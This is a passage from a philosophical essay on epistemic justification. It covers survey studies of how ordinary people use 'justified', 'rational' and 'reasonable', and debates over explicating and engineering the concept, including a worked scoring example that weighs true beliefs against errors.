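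The simplest explanation is that many people in the first experiment meant that a father may, or should, believe in his daughter. But the only evidence the story mentions is what the police have, so a participant might instead think that a lifetime of knowing his daughter justifies Andy's belief, without counting this as part of "the evidence". The experiment shows that the two questions differ, but not that the first one is about morality.

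Nolte and colleagues then looked for a different explanation of the high ratings for "knows". People often describe a situation from a character's point of view, so they may say that Andy knows when they mean only that he feels sure. In a third experiment, 105 people had to choose between "only thinks he knows" and "actually does know", and just 25 per cent chose "actually does know". In a fourth, 275 people faced similar choices about both justification and knowledge. Across the five stories, 47 per cent said that the character was actually justified and 32 per cent that he or she actually knew.

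Nolte and colleagues conclude that their findings overall support the view that knowledge requires justification. However, participants in the fourth experiment were again asked whether Andy is "justified", without any mention of evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the people who think that Andy actually knows also think that the evidence justifies his belief. Comparing averages is also a weak test of a requirement. If knowledge requires justification, nobody should say that a character has knowledge without justification, but some participants could say this even if the average for "justified" is higher.

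In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked a larger and more representative group of 1,295 Americans whether a man called Steve knows certain claims about climate change and astrophysics. They varied how good his justification was, how confident he was and whether the claims were true. Steve's confidence had more than twice as much effect on participants' answers as truth, and his justification had little or no effect. When he was confident, more than half of participants said that he knew even false claims. But according to Nolte and colleagues, plain yes-or-no questions like this one encourage people to take the character's point of view. Fischer and colleagues also decided themselves which justifications were strong, and some participants may have disagreed.

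### The folk conceptual gap

Mortini (2025), in *Epistemic justification and the folk conceptual gap*, argues that most of this research asks people to apply a concept that they probably don't have. He finds three assumptions behind the lottery studies and Nolte and colleagues' experiments:

1. Participants understand that the question is about epistemic justification, and not about moral or practical justification.
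2. Researchers can ask about epistemic justification without first explaining what it is.
3. Researchers can study people's judgements about epistemic justification without relying on any particular theory of it.

Mortini rejects all three. He argues that epistemic justification is a technical concept, so researchers have to explain it before asking people about it, and that any informative explanation will draw on a disputed theory. This is close to Cohen's complaint about "epistemic", but Mortini needs only the weaker claim that people won't understand the term without help, not that it is defective.

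His evidence against the first assumption comes from a study by Jumbly Grindrod of how people use "justify" and "justified" in large collections of texts, or corpora. In a sample of 300 uses of "justified belief" from a corpus of about 40 billion words of English from the web, 91 per cent came from philosophical writing. Outside philosophy, people mostly use these words for actions and emotions, such as a war or someone's anger. A participant who reads that Andy is "justified" may therefore think first of whether he is behaving well.

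Grindrod's other results are less favourable to Mortini. Grindrod sampled 300 sentences in which someone or something justifies a belief. Only 41 per cent were clearly philosophical and another 20 per cent were religious, so about two in five came from other kinds of writing. People also write about justifying claims and conclusions. Even some of the emotions are close to beliefs. "Suspicion" is one of the words that "justified" most typically describes, and whether a suspicion is justified usually depends on the evidence. So people do sometimes use "justified" to evaluate what someone thinks, though much less often than philosophers do.

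People could have the concept even if nobody used the word in this way. They can say that someone has no good reason to think something, that a conclusion doesn't follow or that a rumour is baseless. Mortini himself points out that jurors ask whether the evidence proves guilt, and that people criticise climate-change denial by appealing to the scientific evidence. Grindrod suggests in *How do we talk about our beliefs?* that studying corpora can also help answer Mortini's challenge.

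People probably do, then, regularly evaluate beliefs by the reasons for them, though they have no single word reserved for this. A reformer should want to preserve that practice, but it doesn't show that all these evaluations use one ordinary concept. People sometimes criticise the grounds for a belief, as when they call a rumour baseless, and sometimes the person who holds it, as when they tell a friend that she should have known better.

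### What survives Mortini's criticism

Mortini thinks his objection to the first assumption is most serious for the story about Andy, which involves a crime and a father's loyalty. It is harder to see what moral or practical meaning "justified" could have when the question is whether a lottery ticket has lost. Participants in Ebert and colleagues' surveys also responded to differences in the evidence, as we would expect if they were thinking about epistemic justification. When the belief came from the news, 85 per cent of those who called it justified were totally confident in their answer, compared with 44 per cent when it came from the odds.

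The story about Lois may be an exception. She is deciding whether to buy a ticket, and some participants may have called her justified because it is sensible not to buy one. Harry and Ellen have already bought their tickets and have nothing to decide, so the answers about them are better evidence.

Even if Mortini is right, the lottery studies show that most people will call a belief "justified" on the basis of the odds while denying that it is knowledge, and that more of them will do so if the belief comes from the news. These findings are useful for describing how people use the words, but less useful for testing theories of justification. Turri and Friedman thought that their results counted against equating justified belief with knowledge, insofar as that view is meant to describe how people think. Ebert and colleagues replied that its defenders probably never meant it that way, and that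 Sutton had admitted it conflicts with ordinary judgements.

Participants may also have meant different things by "justified" even if they were all thinking about evidence. Friedman and Turri mention a theory on which a justified belief is one the believer can't be blamed for. If this is what participants had in mind, Littlejohn could accept the results and say that the participants were describing excusable beliefs. A reliabilist could say that relying on odds of ten million to one is a reliable process, and an evidentialist could say that the odds are good evidence. The lottery studies therefore don't favour internalism or externalism. Nolte and colleagues say the same about their own findings.

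Mortini also mentions a 2016 study by Turri, which found that people's evaluations of beliefs generally depend on whether the beliefs are true. He thinks the study doesn't obviously settle questions about justification in particular. But it suggests that ordinary people may judge the false beliefs of Vicki, the deceived believer in the vat, less generously than internalists expect.

The results about Andy give much weaker support to the claim that knowledge requires epistemic justification. But changing the wording between the first two experiments lowered the average by two points on a six-point scale. This still shows that "justified" and "the evidence justifies" can get very different answers, whether or not participants had a philosopher's concept of justification.

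### Asking better questions

Mortini considers improving the surveys by explaining epistemic justification to participants before asking about it. But a short explanation is unlikely to be informative enough, and a longer one may lead participants to the researcher's own theory. For example, participants who have just read that justified beliefs come from reliable processes will probably give answers that favour reliabilism.

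Mortini prefers to reword the question in terms that people already understand. For example, researchers could ask some participants whether Harry's belief is "rational" given the available evidence, and ask others the same question with "reasonable" or "justified" instead. They could also tell participants to set aside moral and practical considerations. If the answers are roughly the same whatever the wording, the researchers can be more confident that they are measuring one thing. He also suggests comparing philosophy students with other people, and checking whether the students' answers match their lecturers' views.

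Mentioning the evidence has a drawback, as Mortini accepts. It would be a poor way to find out what people think about Norman, the clairvoyant who has no evidence for his belief, because the wording would make the answer nearly obvious. A reliabilist would object that the question leaves out the reliability of his clairvoyance, which is the only thing that makes his belief good. Researchers could ask separately whether Norman's belief fits his evidence, whether he is a good source of information and whether he deserves criticism. The answers would cover several of Alston's desiderata, but researchers would still have to find out which of them, if any, people mean by "justified".

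### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Cohen would avoid some of these problems by asking which beliefs are rational, because he thinks competent speakers already understand the word "rational". Mortini grants that this claim has some initial plausibility but notes that it has no clear empirical support.

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, studied how people distinguish "rational" from "reasonable". They examined how the words are used in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and books, and ran experiments with North Americans and with bankers and street merchants in Pakistan. They found that people understand being rational much as economists do, as getting what one wants. Being reasonable also involves paying attention to the particular situation and to other people's interests. For instance, in a Dictator Game one player decides how to share a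 sum of money with another, who has no say. Keeping all of it fits this idea of being rational, while sharing it fits the idea of being reasonable. Participants also used the distinction strategically, preferring a rational person to represent their own side in a dispute and a reasonable person to represent the other side.

These results partly support Cohen, since people evidently do understand "rational". But they seem to understand it in a sense he can't use. If being rational means getting what one wants, it may be rational for the sick scientist to believe, against the medical evidence, that she will recover, and Cohen needs a sense in which that belief isn't rational. The studies therefore give some support to Lyons's warning that a familiar word may be unclear.

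The support is limited because the experiments were about decisions, not beliefs. Someone who uses "rational" for selfish choices in an economic game might still use it for well-supported beliefs about astronomy or medicine. A more direct test would be to ask people whether the scientist's belief is rational, and why.

The distinction also matters for Mortini's alternative wordings. Many people might call Andy's belief that his daughter is innocent reasonable but not rational, because they think a good father gives his child the benefit of the doubt. If so, "reasonable" would bring back the moral considerations that Mortini wanted to exclude.

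It could also cause trouble for Dogramaci, who thinks that people use "irrational" to push each other towards shared rules of reasoning. Grossmann says in *The reasonable irrationality principle* that people often prefer to be reasonable even when this makes them less rational. For someone with this preference, "irrational" may not be much of a criticism. Again, this may be true only of decisions. *Metajudgment*, a review of research in several societies, treats rationality and reasonableness as one of the common dimensions of how people think about good judgement. So anyone who wants to reform "rational" should probably find out how people contrast the two words.

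### Surveys as preparation for explication

Joshua Shepherd and James Justus proposed in 2015 that experiments can help philosophers with the first step of Carnap's method of explication, saying informally which concept (the explicandum) they want to replace. Experiments can show whether a word is ambiguous, how much its use varies and which features of a case affect people's judgements. On this proposal, philosophers use the results to describe the explicandum before they design a replacement, but don't treat the majority's answer as the correct theory.

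Nolte and colleagues' second experiment illustrates what this could achieve, although they didn't intend it as part of an explication. Someone explicating "justified belief" can learn from it that the word "justified" alone may not lead people to think about the evidence. She can then specify that she means how well the evidence supports a belief, not whether loyalty makes it acceptable.

A philosopher may not need a survey to say this. A few examples can be enough for Carnap's first step, and if the new concept is only for statisticians, it may not matter how anyone else uses the word. But a philosopher can't clear up an ambiguity she hasn't noticed, and Turri and Friedman cite research showing that experts are especially bad at predicting what novices will do. Surveys are also more important if the reformer wants the public to adopt the new concept, because people may keep understanding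 the word in its old sense.

We can't always learn from a survey how many concepts people have. Suppose 60 per cent of participants say that Vicki's beliefs are justified and 40 per cent say they aren't. The two groups may have different concepts, or they may share a concept and disagree about how it applies. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could explain that Vicki responds sensibly to her experiences but that her experiences are misleading, and then ask the question again. If most people now say that her beliefs are justified in one way but not in another, the word "justified" was probably ambiguous. If they still disagree, they are more likely to share a concept, though they may just be sticking to their first answers. Ebert and colleagues used a similar method when they presented Harry's cautious belief alongside Jennifer's.

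Experiments could also help after a philosopher has designed a replacement concept. For example, researchers could teach one group a stricter standard for long chains of inference, then test whether its members apply it consistently and reach fewer false conclusions than an untrained group.

But a reformer still has to decide what the concept is for. Friedman and Turri discuss a legal puzzle about a rodeo where 900 of the 1,000 spectators sneaked in without paying. If the organisers sue a spectator picked at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 90 per cent, but courts usually reject cases that rest on such statistics. In experiments by Gary Wells, both judges and members of the public were typically unwilling to hold someone liable on this kind of evidence.

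A survey might find that most people think it is justified to believe that this spectator didn't pay, just as they think it is justified to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, but still don't want him to lose the case. That result wouldn't settle which concept a court should use. A court that wants to make as few mistakes as possible may need a concept on which statistical evidence is enough for justification, while a court that thinks a defendant is entitled to evidence about what he himself did needs a different one. Researchers can find out how many people prefer each aim and how many mistakes each concept would lead to, but the court would still have to decide how much those mistakes matter.

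## Whether a revised concept changes the subject

A court could adopt a new concept of justification and then tell a defendant that his belief is not justified under it. He might reply that he had asked whether his belief was justified, and that the court had answered a different question. P. F. Strawson made a similar objection to Carnap in 1963. He compared explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Scientists may need exact concepts, but Strawson thought that to introduce them for problems about everyday concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

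In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) explains that, for Strawson, a philosophical problem arises when people think about some concept and are driven to a conclusion they can't accept. To solve the problem, a philosopher must either find the mistake or show that the conclusion is acceptable, and must also explain why it seemed otherwise.

Strawson gives the example of a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another. If neither person seems to be mistaken, it can seem to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold. A physicist can replace "warm" with a concept of temperature based on thermometers, and the puzzle disappears because what people feel need not match the reading. But this doesn't tell us what was wrong with the original argument. Strawson thought that ordinary concepts cause such puzzles partly because they serve so many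 purposes. A concept designed for one scientific purpose is unlikely to cause the same puzzle, so it can't explain why the puzzle arose.

### Norma's question

Suppose that Norma, whose senses work perfectly well, starts to worry about her belief that there is a tree in front of her. She reasons as follows:

1. Everything would seem the same to me if I were in a vat.
2. So how things seem gives me no more reason to believe that there is a tree than to believe that I am in a vat.
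3. So my belief about the tree is not justified.

Each step seems plausible to her, but the conclusion seems absurd. A philosopher then tells her that he has replaced "justified" with concept A, the one based on reliability. Norma's eyesight is reliable enough, so her belief qualifies.

By Strawson's standard, this doesn't solve Norma's problem. She wanted to know what was wrong with an argument about justification, and the philosopher has shown only that a similar argument about something else fails. Pinder makes the same criticism of replacing "knowledge" with a reliabilist concept to answer sceptics, who doubt that anyone knows anything about the world around them. Norma may also not find the answer reassuring, since a philosopher in Vicki's position would tell Vicki the same thing and be wrong.

 

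Under concept G, the one based on accessible evidence, Norma's puzzle returns. The concept applies only if her experiences make the tree highly probable, and in her second step she denies that they do. She now has to ask what makes the tree more probable than the vat, given only how things seem. Pinder thinks that a replacement concept that still gives rise to the puzzle does not change the subject, and that its precision may help to solve the puzzle. Norma's new question is hard, but it is clearer than her original one.

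Bradley's contextualism about "justified" could also explain why the argument is tempting. Perhaps Norma ignores the facts about her eyesight when she compares the tree with the vat, but takes them for granted when she finds the conclusion absurd. Pinder suggests a similar explanation for "knowledge".

### Replacing the old concept or adding to it

Carnap replied to Strawson that a natural language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher answered that nobody makes this accusation only because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Norma's problem is about the ordinary concept, so Carnap's comparison doesn't help her.

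Pinder points out that the charge of changing the subject applies only if the philosopher gives up the old concept. If the philosopher keeps "justified" and adds concept A, Norma can still ask her question, and concept A might help to answer it. Maher suggested that a philosopher could answer such a question by translating a claim into exact terms, finding out whether the translation is true, and arguing that the original is probably true too, because the old and new concepts have agreed in other cases.

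This argument would be weak in Norma's case, because although people do call most reliable everyday beliefs justified, she is asking whether they are right to do so. Strawson also thought that when a new concept helps, most of the help comes from explaining how it is related to the old one. Pinder thinks Strawson underrated the new concept's contribution but agrees that the explanation is essential. Internalists and reliabilists disagree about exactly that explanation in the case of "justified" and concept A.

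Whether a philosopher has changed the subject also depends on what the subject was. Pinder considers three projects that someone interested in scepticism might have, and the table gives his verdict on using a reliabilist concept of knowledge in each.

| Project | Adding the new concept | Replacing the old concept |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the sceptical puzzle | May be essential | Changes the subject |
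| Understanding what people call "knowledge" | May be essential | May change the subject, or else contributes little |
| Classifying the states people can be in, such as belief and knowledge | May be essential | May be essential |

Alston's list of desiderata and a concept designed for choosing informants both belong to the third project. Strawson's objection applies to this work only if its supporters also claim to have answered Norma.

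For the second project, Sawyer's *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering* explains how a word's meaning could change while its topic stays the same. She uses Tyler Burge's example of Alf, who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him arthritis occurs only in joints. They disagree about a single disease, because their thoughts are connected to it by their relation to the disease itself, not by their beliefs about it. Sawyer thinks a whole community can likewise be wrong about a topic and later revise how it uses the word.

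If "justified" picks out a single property in this way, a reformer can propose a new account of it without changing the subject. But the account could then be false, whereas Carnap thought explications are only more or less satisfactory. And if Alston is right that the word never picked out a single property, there is no single topic to preserve.

### How much a replacement has to keep

Quine had already described a more relaxed view in 1960, on which a philosopher identifies the functions that make an unclear expression worth keeping and finds something clearer that performs them. Other features of the replacement are "don't-cares". For example, on Gottlob Frege's method, the number 3 is the class of all three-member classes, while on John von Neumann's it is the class containing 0, 1 and 2. These definitions conflict, but people can count with either, so Quine saw no need to ask which is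 right. He concluded that "explication is elimination", meaning that people find they can manage without the old notion, and puzzles that came only from needless ways of talking disappear.

A follower of Quine could tell Norma that once she knows how probable the tree is on her evidence and how reliable her eyesight is, there is nothing left to ask. This is a good answer if those two facts give her everything she wanted from "justified". But Quine admitted that his favourite example, the ordered pair, is unusual because mathematicians can state everything they want from it in one short condition. Nobody has such a condition for "justified", and internalists and reliabilists would probably disagree about which features don't matter.

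Replacing "justified" with several concepts also differs from Quine's examples, in which a mathematician can choose either Frege's numbers or von Neumann's because each serves every purpose numbers are needed for. People would need both concept G and concept A, since each serves only some of the purposes of "justified", and they would have to decide which to use when the two conflict.

A stricter approach is to list a few features that any replacement must keep, as Eder does with her three conditions. Such a list rules out trivial solutions. Suppose a philosopher defines a justified belief as one held by a creature that consists mostly of water. All human beliefs would then be justified, but this would not answer any serious question about them. The definition fails Eder's first condition, because consisting of water doesn't make anyone's beliefs probable. Jennifer Nado gives a similar example,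 in which someone "solves" the problem of free will by defining free will as being a water molecule.

A list of conditions is less suitable when several concepts together replace one. Suppose a reformer replaces "justified" with one concept for beliefs that the evidence supports and another for beliefs that the believer can't be blamed for holding. An exhausted person may be blameless for trusting a botched calculation even if nothing makes the result probable, so the second concept fails Eder's first condition. She needn't object, since her conditions are for concepts of rationality, but it would be a mistake to require every replacement for "justified" to meet them.

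Nado's own view, which she calls radical functionalism, avoids this problem. She allows new concepts to differ from the old one in meaning and in what they apply to, as long as the new scheme as a whole fills every needed function. She thinks changing the subject is sometimes an improvement. For example, chemists were right to stop talking about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and talk about oxygen instead.

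Even Carnap's example of fish supports her. Many biologists now classify animals by common ancestry, and the smallest group of this kind that includes all fish also includes humans. No single group in the new system is a clear successor to "fish", but that doesn't make the system a bad replacement for the old one.

Herman Cappelen objects to such approaches because he thinks there is no satisfactory account of what a concept's function is. Nado replies that people certainly have purposes and use concepts to achieve them, just as someone can use a hammer as a paperweight. If a new concept fails to serve a purpose the old one served, she would ask whether another concept could serve it, whether people could keep the old concept for it, or whether they still need to achieve it.

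In the case of "justified", people could use concept G to decide what to believe, concept A to choose informants, and a concept of excusable belief to assign blame. They could also keep the word "irrational" to influence how others reason, which Dogramaci thinks is its function. An internalist who objects that concept A gives the wrong verdict about Vicki would have to say what purpose the ordinary verdict serves.

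People would lose the convenience of a single word. A doctor can currently call a colleague's suspicion justified without saying whether she means that the evidence supports it or that the colleague is usually right. Nado counts ease of use as a consideration, so this loss is a disadvantage, though having to be more specific might prevent some misunderstandings.

It is harder to say whether the new scheme would lose anything by leaving Norma's question unanswered. Nado thinks that if a concept is faulty, the questions people ask with it may be misguided too. Someone who thinks Norma's question is important will say the scheme leaves out a needed function. Radical functionalism doesn't settle this dispute, because it doesn't determine which functions people need.

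### A job description for justification

Fassio and McKenna (2015), in *Revisionary Epistemology*, apply a similar idea to knowledge. They distinguish a descriptive project, which asks what knowledge is, from a normative project, which asks what it should be like. If the answers differ, a revisionary project proposes that we change our account of knowledge to match the normative answer. They think there are good reasons to attempt this. Their method is to list what we expect knowledge to do for us, which they call a "job description", and then ask what knowledge would have to be like to do it. Craig also started from what people need, but he was trying to explain the existing concept of knowledge, while Fassio and McKenna allow the result to differ from it.

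The method is harder to apply to justification. People talk about knowledge every day, so they have some idea of what they expect from it. But "justified belief" is mainly a philosophers' phrase, so an account of its purpose might only reflect the theories of whoever writes it. An internalist would probably start with guidance, and a reliabilist with picking out informants. It would be better to start with what people do when they make everyday remarks such as "you have no good reason to think that".

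The functions may also conflict, as they do in the case of Norman, who is a good informant but has no reason to trust his own visions. If one concept has to support both judgments, it needs two standards, so a reformer might as well specify the two functions separately.

A revisionary project also has to compare what justification should be with what it is. If Alston is right that justification is not a single thing, this comparison can't be made. But the normative project doesn't need it. A reformer can still list what inquirers need concepts to do and design concepts that do it, even if none of them revises a single original concept.

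### Accepting everyday claims

Eve Kitsik asks how a philosopher who adopts a stricter standard can still challenge what ordinary people say. In one of her examples, John lights a cigarette and says he knows that smoking causes lung cancer, but can't resist. A sceptic replies that John doesn't even know that he isn't a brain in a vat. Kitsik thinks the sceptic has misinterpreted John, like someone who denies that a salad bowl is empty because a few scraps remain. She suggests that the sceptic should admit to using "know" more strictly than John does. But then it is unclear how the sceptic is disagreeing with him.

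Kitsik answers that people form some beliefs for practical aims, such as survival and well-being, and others for the sake of an intellectual achievement that is valuable in itself. The sceptic can accept what John said as a practical belief but reject it as a theoretical one, because it relies on a standard for knowledge that is too lax for theory. The sceptic is then criticising the standard rather than John. Kitsik doesn't want everyone to adopt the sceptic's standard for practical purposes, since courts would then have to rule out the vat scenario before they could imprison anyone.

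An epistemologist could treat "justified" in the same way. Suppose a plumber traces a leak through ten fairly reliable inferences and says he is justified in believing it is behind the kitchen wall. An epistemologist with a stricter standard for long chains of inference could accept his reasoning as grounds to look there first, but refuse to rely on a similar chain in a scientific theory. Kitsik's distinction might also help explain Norma's puzzle, because she may have started with an everyday standard and switched to a theoretical one without noticing.

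The distinction is less useful for inquiry in general. Kitsik grants that some fields, such as normative ethics, may have both practical and theoretical aims, but thinks the distinction is clear enough when we compare everyday conversations with philosophical ones. But a medical researcher may want both to understand a disease and to treat it. She doesn't seem to have two separate beliefs about whether a drug works, so it is unclear which standard she should use.

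### Whether epistemologists can change what "justified" means

Even if a new concept would be better, reformers may not be able to give an old word a new meaning. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, discusses Cappelen's argument for this view. Cappelen is an externalist about meaning, which is a different view from externalism about justification. He thinks a word's meaning depends on facts such as how people introduced it, passed it on and have used it since. Nobody has all this information, so he concludes that changes in meaning are "inscrutable" and "out of our control". If he is right, an epistemologist who announces that "justified" will now mean "reliably formed" can't predict whether the word will come to mean that.

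Several philosophers have replied to Cappelen. Steffen Koch argues that groups can have some control over meanings in the long run. Mark Pinder argues that reformers can work largely with what individual speakers mean by a word, whatever it means in the language as a whole. Jared Riggs thinks that the kind of meaning Cappelen describes isn't what reformers care about.

Thomasson adds that Cappelen's view makes meaning more mysterious than it needs to be. In the everyday sense, we know what "desk" means, and we can correct a four-year-old who asks for toast and then complains that it is toasted. Thomasson thinks of words as cultural artefacts with norms of use, which people can try to change as they change other social norms.

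The problem is smaller for a technical term. Epistemologists who want to revise "justified belief" have relatively few people to persuade, and those people are used to reading definitions. An author can say at the start of an article that she will use "justified" to mean "reliably formed", and her readers can follow her argument even if the word keeps its old meaning in English. This is enough for many purposes of inquiry. But epistemologists have no body like the International Astronomical Union that can adopt a definition for them.

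Agreeing on a definition may not change how people think, either. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, discusses Edouard Machery's example of the word "innate". Machery thinks scientists believe they are using a technical concept but still make unreliable inferences from the everyday one. For instance, they may assume that a trait typical of a species must also be hard to change. He recommends that they stop using the word.

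Something similar could happen with "justified". A philosopher who defines it as "reliably formed" might still slip into thinking that Norman was entitled to trust his visions. She would be safer writing "reliably formed" throughout.

Reformers who want to change how the public thinks also face a moral objection. Rachel Sterken suggests that they can simply talk as if a word already had its new meaning. Christian Nimtz thinks it may be enough to convince the few people whom other speakers defer to. Kitsik argues that if reformers use such methods to improve people's thinking without consulting them, those people could reasonably feel that the reformers had violated their sovereignty over their own minds. She compares this to a doctor who steers a patient towards an operation by saying that 99 per cent of patients survive, instead of openly recommending it and giving reasons.

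Kitsik thinks other considerations could outweigh this objection, but doubts that improving the thinking of the people concerned is enough on its own. The objection could apply to a campaign to make people call long chains of shaky inferences "irrational", if the campaign relied on influential speakers and never explained the problem. It doesn't apply to epistemologists who publish arguments for a new definition and let readers decide.

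Dogramaci thinks that only social pressure can change people's most basic rules of reasoning. If he is right, reformers can't always rely on explanation. But many people can follow the arithmetic behind long chains of inference, so in this case reformers could at least start by explaining it.

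## How rival concepts of justification can be ranked

To explain why people should stop trusting long chains of shaky inferences, a reformer needs to know what they would gain. She might claim that people with a stricter concept of justification reach fewer false conclusions. But someone can ask whether she is justified in believing this. She could appeal to the ordinary standard, which relies on the concept she wants to replace, or to the new one, but then she assumes that it is already good enough to use.

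### Checking a ruler against itself

McPherson and Plunkett compare this problem to checking a ruler's accuracy against the ruler itself. Some concepts would pass such a check too easily. For example, a community might count a belief as justified if the elders endorse it. If the elders say that this is the best concept of justification, then by the community's own standard everyone is justified in believing that it is.

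Passing the check therefore shows very little, but failing it is a bad sign. Suppose a philosopher says that beliefs are justified only if they follow from self-evident truths. Her belief that this concept serves inquiry best doesn't follow from self-evident truths, so it is unjustified by her own standard.

The circle would be vicious if a concept's only support came from applying that same concept. But the same beliefs about the evidence are often justified under rival concepts. Suppose researchers compare people's answers with the correct ones and find that training in a stricter standard for long chains of inference reduces mistakes. Their belief in this result fits the evidence accessible to them, as concept G requires, and comes from a reliable process, as concept A requires, so people who favor either concept can accept it.

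This doesn't answer someone who doubts that any evidence supports any belief. McPherson and Plunkett think a defender of our normative concepts can borrow from epistemologists who accept some replies to scepticism that seem circular. But *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics* (2022) argues against the hope that questions about which concepts to use are easier to answer than traditional philosophical questions.

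### Weighing truth against error

People can agree about how many mistakes each concept leads to and still disagree about which concept serves inquiry better. Here is an example with invented numbers. By a strict concept, 60 of a research group's hypotheses are justified, and 54 of those are true. By a lenient concept, 80 are justified, and 68 of those are true. Suppose the researchers believe exactly the hypotheses that count as justified. They score 1 for each true belief, lose w for each false one, and score nothing when they suspend judgement. The totals are:

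Strict concept: 54 − 6w

Lenient concept: 68 − 12w

The strict concept has the higher total only if 6w is greater than 14, which means that w must be more than about 2.33.

| Cost of an error (w) | Strict concept | Lenient concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 68 |
| 1 | 48 | 56 |
| 2 | 42 | 44 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 24 | 8 |

If the 60 hypotheses are all among the 80, the lenient concept adds 14 true beliefs and 6 false ones. An astronomer choosing which objects to observe again might welcome the extra beliefs, because another look will expose most of the mistakes, but a pharmacologist deciding which drugs are safe to combine probably wouldn't.

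Comparing percentages doesn't avoid the problem, because a concept that let people believe only a single certainty would score higher than both the strict concept, under which 90 per cent of beliefs are true, and the lenient one, under which 85 per cent are. Counting true beliefs and ignoring false ones has the opposite fault, because it favours concepts that let people believe as much as possible.

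A threshold such as concept G's 0.9 involves the same choice. A belief with probability p has an expected score of p − w(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). If w is 9, the threshold is 0.9. So someone who adopts that threshold because beliefs above it have a positive expected score treats an error as nine times as bad as a true belief is good.

We therefore can't rank the strict and lenient concepts by how well they serve inquiry until someone chooses w. If the pharmacologist chooses a high value because patients could die, her ranking depends partly on practical consequences. Someone who wants a purely epistemic ranking has to say how bad errors are apart from the harm they do, and they can't work that out by counting true and false beliefs. But some rankings hold for any value of w. For example, a concept that led to 56 true beliefs and 5 false ones would rank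 above the strict concept.

The score also treats all true beliefs as equally valuable. In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo takes the broader view that concepts are epistemically better if they help people achieve epistemic aims, including forming accurate, explanatory and fruitful theories. On this view, 54 truths about what causes a disease could be worth more than 68 about the colours of hospital walls. This is more realistic, but inquirers then have to weigh explanation against accuracy as well as truth against error.

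### Revisions that bring epistemic loss

Political benefits would add another consideration. Simion (2018), in *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering*, limits how far such benefits can justify changing a concept. She doesn't think a concept has to be defective before we may improve it. But suppose that excluding red deer from the concept of deer would somehow help bumblebees, which pollinate crops and so benefit the economy. If the present concept serves biologists well, it seems wrong to change it for this reason.

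Simion compares the case to a demon who threatens to punish anyone who doesn't desire a cup of mud. The threat is a reason to desire the mud, but doesn't make the mud desirable. Similarly, she thinks that the function of a concept is to represent the world, so a benefit to bumblebees doesn't make a concept of deer any better as a concept. On her proposal, people should revise a concept if and only if:

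- they have reason to do so, all things considered
- the revision does not bring epistemic loss.

She allows that a harmful revision could be permissible if millions of lives were at stake, but says the result would not be a better concept. So her "should" probably concerns what improves a concept, rather than what people should do all things considered.

One objection to Simion's proposal is that it would protect a concept of woman that represented women accurately but harmed them. She accepts this, though she suspects that the actual concept does harm because it represents women badly. Another objection is that biologists could keep their concept of deer while lawmakers used a different one. She replies that epistemic and practical aims can also conflict within a single context, and that a small group that uses a word differently may not be revising the concept. If a family decides to call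 a cup of tea a "deer", for example, they haven't changed the concept of deer.

That reply is less persuasive for justification, because a court and a laboratory could use separate concepts of it without either losing any knowledge. It need not matter to either whether anyone has revised the original concept.

Simion also considers the objection that her proposal allows too much. Some philosophers think that the way people use the concept of money helps to determine what money is. If so, changing the concept would change the facts to match, with little risk of epistemic loss. Simion accepts that even a small benefit could then justify a change, provided it outweighed the drawbacks. If being justified is likewise a status that people confer on beliefs, her limit would hardly restrict reformers of "justified". It would restrict them more if being justified, like being a deer, doesn't depend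 on how people use the concept.

It is also unclear what counts as a loss in the researchers' example. Switching to the strict concept loses 14 true beliefs, while switching to the lenient one adds 6 errors. If both changes count as losses, the researchers must keep whichever concept they started with. At one point Simion describes a loss as ending up with less knowledge about the world. If the researchers' true beliefs are knowledge, this would rule out switching to the strict concept but not to the lenient one, however bad errors are. If only a net loss matters, the researchers need a value for w before they can apply her limit.

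Her premise about function can also be questioned. Belleri, in *On Pluralism and Conceptual Engineering*, asks whether concepts have only one function. If Dogramaci is right that people use "irrational" to influence how others reason, then this concept has a function besides representing the world.

### Whether any concept is special

Simion and her critics assume that some epistemic gains and losses really matter. In *Meta-Skepticism*, Risberg asks what could make one epistemic concept more important than another. He begins with the concept of a house, which excludes tents and houseboats. People could easily have had a similar concept that included them. Similarly, many possible concepts resemble the concepts of knowledge and justification. Alston's 2005 book lists sixteen conceptions of justified or rational belief, and Risberg thinks each could correspond to a different concept.

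If Norma finds out that her belief about the tree is justified in the ordinary sense, it still doesn't meet a more demanding concept of justification, which would apply only if she could tell from how things seem that she is not in a vat. Saying that the ordinary concept is the one we have is a weak reply. If French speakers had a concept of knowledge that was easier to satisfy than the Finnish one, nobody would conclude that the French were safer from scepticism.

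Risberg uses "meta-skepticism" for the view that it makes no sense to call some of these concepts epistemically more important than others. Unlike an ordinary sceptic, who says that Norma's belief is unjustified, a meta-sceptic can grant that it is justified and ask why that matters. Risberg considers several replies and finds problems with all of them.

One way to rank concepts is by whether they match real divisions in nature. Philosophers often illustrate this with "grue", which applies to things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Green things seem to have something in common that grue things lack. But Risberg borrows an example from Eklund to show that matching a natural division may not be the right kind of importance. In the example, a community likes salty food, so its word "tasty" picks out food with enough sodium. The word matches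 a chemical division, but this doesn't mean that the community has better taste. Similarly, if reliability turned out to be a natural kind, this alone wouldn't show that reliabilists had the best concept of justification.

Pérez Carballo also doubts that matching natural divisions is what makes a concept epistemically good. His example is hardness, which engineers test by denting a material or by scratching it. These tests can rank two kinds of steel differently. There may be no single property of hardness, but the concept is still useful. He admits he has no alternative account of what makes concepts good. His example suggests a defence of "justified", which could also be useful without picking out a single property. But when tests of hardness disagree, engineers have to say which one they used, and epistemologists would have to do the same with justification.

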